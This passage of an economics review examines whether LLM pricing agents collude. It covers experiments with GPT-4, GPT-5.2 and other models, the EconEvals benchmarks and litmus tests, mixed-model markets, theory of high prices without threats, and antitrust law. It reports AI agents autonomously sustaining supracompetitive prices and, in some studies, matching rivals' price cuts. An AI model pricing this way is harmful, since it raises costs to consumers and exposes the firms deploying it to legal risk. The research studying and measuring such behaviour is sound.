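A harder problem is that the sentences about price wars also tell the agent not to cut prices. An agent that simply follows its notes would charge more after reading "avoid drastic drops in our price", whatever reason came next. Fish and colleagues did not test the same advice without the mention of a price war. Implantation therefore shows that the written plans influence prices, which was not obvious beforehand, but it does not show that the agent charges more because it expects retaliation.

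The experiment with early profit raises a similar doubt. Its agents were 1.7 times as likely as P2 agents to discuss price wars in their plans, yet they charged nearly identical prices. Fish and colleagues suggest that the instruction gave agents less reason to care about the future but may also have made them think about it more, and that these two effects may have cancelled out. Talk of price wars may equally have little to do with the price level.

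### Does a price cut bring retaliation?

Fish and colleagues also looked at how the agents reacted to each other's prices. They estimated this equation from periods 101 to 300 of the GPT-4 runs:

pᵢ(t) = constant + γ · pᵢ(t − 1) + δ · pⱼ(t − 1) + error

Here pᵢ is the agent's own price and pⱼ is the rival's. A positive δ means an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less, and a positive γ means its prices change slowly. Under P1, δ was 0.103 and γ was 0.484. Under P2, δ was 0.022, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and γ was 0.280. Fish and colleagues see these results as consistent with reward and punishment, with punishment stronger and longer-lasting under P1.

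But punishment this mild would not stop a firm from cheating. In the earlier example, a firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65 and earns about 7.4 extra. If the cut lasts one period, the P1 coefficients imply that the rival charges about 0.03 less in the next period, and that this reduction roughly halves each period after that. The rival's response reduces the cheating firm's profit by about 2.7 in total, so the cut is still profitable. The agents might react more sharply to a large cut than to everyday price changes, but an average over ordinary periods cannot show that.

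A positive δ can also arise without punishment. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a firm maximizing only its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, because that is its best reply. In this market, at prices between the Nash and monopoly levels, such a firm would lower its price by about 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cut, far more than GPT-4 did. Tran and Yu ran the same regression on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, after telling it that future profits did not count. Its δ was twice GPT-4's, although an agent given that instruction has no reason to punish a rival.

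The link between a higher δ and higher prices is also doubtful. Garra (2026) repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but this time δ was larger under P2, where the average price was below the Nash level.

| Model and instructions | δ | Prices reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 | 0.103 | High, with near-monopoly profits | Fish and colleagues |
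| GPT-4, P2 | 0.022 | Nearly halfway to monopoly | Fish and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 0.077 | Above Nash | Garra |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 0.165 | Below Nash | Garra |
| gpt-oss-20b, P1 | 0.07 | Slightly above Nash | Tran and Yu |
| gpt-oss-20b, P1, current profit only | 0.21 | Slightly above Nash | Tran and Yu |

In a more direct test, Tran and Yu copied a running market, made one firm in the copy cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original. They did not test GPT-4, but GPT-5.2 under P1 matched the cut in full, lowering its price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, when 0.37 would have maximised its current profit. When they told it to consider only current profit, it lowered its price by 0.45 per unit and returned almost completely to its earlier price in the next period. GPT-5.2 therefore responds to price cuts in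 a way that could sustain a cartel.

However, only two of the eight runs by Tran and Yu settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, not significantly above the Nash level. Their runs lasted only 100 periods, and in two of them prices were still falling at the end. The 21 longer runs by Fish and colleagues averaged 1.22 times the Nash profit, well within the margin of error of the shorter runs' average. Tran and Yu also could not establish that cutting prices was unprofitable, because the estimates of gain and loss were too noisy.

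Even a full cycle of price cut, retaliation and recovery may not prove that punishment sustains the high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes earlier work on Q-learning, which found that strategies without a real scheme of reward and punishment can produce the same pattern.

Fish and colleagues have become more careful about using the word "collude". In the November 2024 abstract, they wrote that the agents "autonomously collude". In August 2026, they wrote instead that the agents "autonomously reach supracompetitive prices and profits". The paper still uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion", but in the broad sense that does not require punishment.

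### Strategy, or failure to find the competitive price?

The agents might also charge high prices because they never discover that a lower price would earn more. They often begin far above the Nash price and may stop searching once profits look good. When Fish and colleagues clustered the agents' plans, the theme most typical of P1 was staying within a price range that had been profitable so far. Another common theme was reducing production costs, which the agents could not do.

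In the monopoly test, GPT-4 quickly found the best price, which is evidence against simple incompetence as the explanation for its high prices. But a monopolist earns the same profit whenever it charges the same price, while the best price against a rival changes as the rival's price does. Tran and Yu used a more relevant test, in which the rival always charges the monopoly price and the agent should learn to undercut it at 1.66. The model gpt-oss-20b did so, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, often copied the rival's price. Without a similar test for GPT-4, it is hard to know whether it could have found the profitable lower price.

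Some of GPT-4's behaviour looks like a mistake. No strategy explains its prices above the monopoly level, because both firms would earn more by charging less. The P1 agents that faced P2 agents also kept charging more and earning less than their rivals, although they set somewhat lower prices than they did against another P1 agent.

The evidence that GPT-5.2 priced strategically is stronger. When Tran and Yu told it that only current profit counted, it settled almost exactly at the Nash price in six runs. It could evidently find the competitive price, so its higher prices in the other runs depended on the instruction to care about the future. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its answers with that instruction and 2 per cent without it.

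Researchers don't know why an LLM would try to avoid price wars, and they cannot yet trace this kind of behaviour to particular documents in a model's training data. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that models learn it partly from published material on antitrust, including papers like their own.

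## EconEvals, later experiments and antitrust law

When an LLM charges a high price, it may be avoiding competition, or it may have failed to find a better price. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) try to measure the two separately. Their benchmarks test how well a model does an economic task that has a best answer, while their litmus tests record how it trades off conflicting aims when no answer is correct.

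### Three business tasks

In each benchmark an agent runs part of a simulated business for 100 periods. It has to discover the rules by trial and error, and it can look up past results and keep notes.

- In procurement, the agent has a budget and a list of deals on equipment, but doesn't know how effective each product is. Its score is the number of workers its best plan supports, as a percentage of the maximum.
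- In scheduling, it assigns workers to tasks without knowing who prefers or suits what. After each attempt it learns of at least one worker and task that would both be better off with each other. A score of 100 means that no such pairs are left at the end, and 0 means as many as in a random assignment.
- In pricing, it sets prices for a firm without rivals while demand shifts in a regular pattern. Its score is its profit over the last 50 periods, as a percentage of the maximum.

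The basic versions have 12 products, 10 workers or a single price to set. The hard ones have 100 products, 50 workers or 10 prices, with a medium level in between. These are the average scores on 12 hard cases of each task:

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
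| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

The eight models came out between May 2024 and November 2025. Over that period, the trend lines rise by 41 points a year for procurement, 50 for scheduling and 18 for pricing. These rates are rough because there are so few models, but the newest two are far ahead of the others on procurement and scheduling.

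Some of the low scores are worse than they look. In scheduling, a program that picks one of the reported pairs at random and matches them scores 76 on the hard cases, more than every model except GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In pricing, a score of 71.9 means giving up 28 per cent of the available profit. Fish and colleagues suggest that where margins are thin, an agent might need to score over 90 or 95 to be worth using.

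### What a litmus score can tell us

In the simplest litmus test, Patience versus Impatience, a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Fish and colleagues vary the sum and the delay, and ask each question 20 times. For a given delay, a perfectly consistent model would switch from taking the $100 to waiting once the later sum reached a fixed threshold. At 5 per cent interest, compounded continuously, the threshold for a one-year delay is $105.13. The litmus score is the interest rate that best fits the model's choices.

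Even random choices have a best-fitting interest rate, so the reliability score measures how closely the model's choices match those of a perfectly consistent chooser. A perfect match scores 1, and random answers score 0.5. A model might also be bad at calculating interest, so for the competency score, Fish and colleagues tell it which rate to use and count how often it chooses correctly.

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models, and 14 had implied rates between 3.8 and 7.5 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro were less patient, at 11.4 and 11.3 per cent. To see whether small changes to the prompt mattered, they gave the user one of 36 names and repeated the test on six models. The choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in scores, and the name had no significant effect. But changing the name is a mild test of sensitivity to the prompt. In the pricing experiment, prompts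 P1 and P2 gave the agent different instructions about what to pay attention to, and that changed prices a great deal.

In Efficiency versus Equality, the agent assigns tasks to four workers for 30 periods. Workers are paid according to the size of their tasks, and the company earns more if its most productive workers get the biggest ones. Equal pay costs the company about 30 per cent of its revenue. Scores range from 0, for choosing equality, to 1, for choosing revenue. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69 and every other model scored below 0.35.

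Claude Opus 4.1 did the task well but did not make the same trade-off each time. Its competency score was 0.97 and its reliability was only 0.65, because each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. So even with its high competency, its litmus score of 0.19 does not establish a clear preference for equality.

Fish and colleagues also compared these scores with a 2025 study by Westwood and coauthors, in which Americans rated the political slant of LLM answers. Among the only four companies compared, those whose models leaned more towards equality also had models with a stronger perceived slant towards the Democratic Party. OpenAI's finding that its GPT-5 models show less political bias than its earlier ones adds a little support, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.23 and 0.21 for efficiency, against 0.07 or less for the older OpenAI models. Fish and colleagues call this evidence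 preliminary.

### The collusion test

Collusiveness versus Competitiveness turns the earlier pricing experiment into a litmus test:

1. Two agents set prices for competing firms for 300 periods, in the market with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Most models have 21 runs, and GPT-4.1 has 12.
2. The average price over the last 50 periods goes on a scale from 0 (Nash) to 1 (monopoly). Prices below or above that range count as 0 or 1.
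3. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores from the separate runs.
4. The competency score is the share of three further runs in which the model passes the earlier test of pricing without a rival.

| Model | Litmus score | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3/3 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2/3 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3/3 | 0.72 |
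| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3/3 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0/3 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.14 | 3/3 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3/3 | 0.94 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is weak evidence of its tendency to compete, since the model never found the best price even without a rival. A reliability score of 0.61 is close to the worst possible result, because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

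GPT-5 priced almost exactly at the competitive level, whereas its successor GPT-5.2 set prices about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning setting and with a different agent design. The new model, the reasoning setting or the agent design could explain the higher prices, so a company could not safely assume that a model will price competitively because an earlier version did.

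### Markets that mix different models

Firms in real markets may well buy pricing tools built on different LLMs. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such markets with four firms, using a shortened version of P1. Four firms compete harder than two, so the Nash price falls to 1.33, while the monopoly price rises to 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, all cheap models with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee tested four copies of each model, two copies each of every pair of models, and all four models together, running each market 20 times for 200 periods.

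The profit index in this table is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit:

| Firms in the market | Profit index | Mean price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
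| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT firms earned less than the Nash profit because prices in most of their markets drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator looking only at profits might mistake this for competition. A competency test would probably have screened out GPT-5 Nano.

Markets with Gemini in them tended to settle at higher prices, largely because Gemini started higher. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices quickly, then almost stopped changing them after about 30 periods. But in four of the all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, well above the monopoly price.

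Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market.

When the models in a market differed, the one that kept its price high usually earned less than the ones that followed. In the Gemini and DeepSeek markets, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek firm a profit advantage equal to 28 per cent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. Across the two-and-two markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

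These results also bear on whether punishing price cuts keeps prices high. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude, which kept the most profitable prices, responded about half the time when a rival undercut them. After that, Gemini lowered its price only 22 per cent of the time when a rival had just undercut it, and Claude 18 per cent. The early responses may have discouraged rivals from trying again, but inertia would also explain the pattern. Lee acknowledges that the ranking of models will date quickly and that larger models may behave differently.

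### Firms that choose quantities

In some industries, firms decide how much to produce and the market sets the price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. In nine runs with two GPT-4 firms, output fell to as little as half the Nash level. Average prices ranged from 1.1 to more than 1.8 times the Nash price.

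They also tested GPT-4 against a program that always made the most profitable response to the previous period's output. In all three runs GPT-4 settled close to the Nash quantities, which is useful evidence that it could find the competitive outcome when its opponent competed. Deshpande and Jacobson go further and argue that GPT-4 restricted output deliberately, because two such programs would have reached the Nash outcome within a few steps from any point in the runs. That argument is weaker because the program can work out the best response from the profit formula, which GPT-4 never saw.

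With five unequal firms, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. The largest four held back production, and the smallest produced more than its Nash quantity and sometimes earned over twice its Nash profit. Replacing the two largest firms' LLMs with the best-response program lowered prices almost to the Nash level. Each version of the market had only three runs.

### High prices without threats

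Economists usually look for punishment when they suspect collusion. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that prices can stay high without punishment. Their result concerns simple learning algorithms, not LLMs.

A "no-regret" pricing algorithm learns from past rounds until no single fixed price would have earned the seller more. A stricter version, "no-swap-regret", also rules out gains from replacing every use of one price with another. When two sellers both use the stricter version, prices become competitive. But one seller might use a no-regret algorithm while the other draws its price at random each round with fixed probabilities, ignoring its rival.

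A small example shows how this raises prices. One customer buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1, and production costs nothing, so competition would push the price to about 0. The random seller charges 1 in 37 per cent of rounds and spreads its other prices between 0.37 and 1 so that

probability of charging more than p = 0.37/p

A learner that charges p sells with probability 0.37/p and earns about 0.37 on average, whatever p it picks in that range. Tilting the probabilities slightly makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The learner then sells whenever the random seller charges 1. The random seller makes the sale in the other 63 per cent of rounds, at lower prices, and also averages 0.37. The customer pays about 0.74 on average.

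Neither seller punishes the other, and neither has a reason to switch algorithm. The forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues and Tran and Yu used to test for retaliation would not flag this market, because the random seller would not react. The economist Mallesh Pai explained in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator has little basis for objecting to a price. Aaron Roth, who helped prove the theorem, added that a seller could have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

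Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to the word "collusion" because it takes at least two sellers to collude. Here the learner is doing what a competitive firm should do, and only the random seller is behaving uncompetitively. Hartline still thinks regulators should act against sellers like the random one, but admits that it may be hard to tell a manipulative seller from a naive one. According to Quanta Magazine, Hartline would prefer to allow only no-swap-regret algorithms. Hartline and coauthors have devised a way to check for that property without seeing the code. This rule would spare regulators from proving intent, but they would have to restrict every seller's choice of software.

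### Why the law looks for an agreement

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so courts generally look for an agreement between competitors. Firms usually break no law if they merely watch each other and match prices, which is known as tacit collusion. Parallel prices alone do not violate EU competition law either. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which involve some contact between firms.

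This rule is a poor fit for independent pricing agents. In the experiments, the agents exchanged nothing but prices, and nobody told them to cooperate. Many scholars conclude that the law has a gap. Sethi (2026) disagrees in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people do not apply to algorithms. One traditional reason is that a court cannot sensibly order managers to ignore their rivals' prices. A court could more easily order a firm to change its software, although for an LLM somebody would have to know which change would work.

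The existing rule is easier to apply to shared pricing software, because a supplier that collects data from competitors can act as a go-between. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that some US states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly. The rule is harder to apply to two shops that separately buy access to the same LLM, because they share a supplier but need not share data or know what the other is using.

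Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer argue that LLMs create a further problem because harmless-looking wording can change prices substantially. A merchant could write a prompt like P1 in good faith, and a ban on telling software to collude would not cover it. Prompting agents not to collude may not help much either. In a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and coauthors, described by Lee, such a prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

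It is also unclear which firm a regulator should hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, the firm that led prices up often gained less than a follower, so the regulator would often have to choose between punishing the leader and punishing the firm that gained most.

In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official for criminal antitrust enforcement, gave remarks entitled "Old Crime, New Code", which Fish and colleagues quote. He warned that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This raises the standard of care for firms that use LLMs, but it does not make high prices illegal without an agreement.

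### From the laboratory to real markets

Sceptics doubt that these results apply to real markets, which have more sellers, changing demand, new entrants and people who set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) supports part of this view with a theoretical model in which high prices can collapse if even one human seller stops using an AI agent. The model assumes that the human follows a no-regret strategy, but a busy shopkeeper might just copy the going price. Lee's market with all four models also fits the sceptical view, since half of its runs ended near the Nash level. The Gemini and Claude markets do not fit it, because they mixed models from different companies and still came closest of all to monopoly profit.

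Another objection is that firms would never hand pricing to such software. Fish and colleagues reply that some already do. They cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and coauthors, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but software that judges demand better could have this effect without collusion.

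The more telling field evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and coauthors, which Lee summarises. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the higher margins came from how the two programs interacted, because software that merely helped each station price better should have raised margins even with one adopter. The programs were not LLMs, and the pattern does not show whether they punished price cuts or were just slow to compete.
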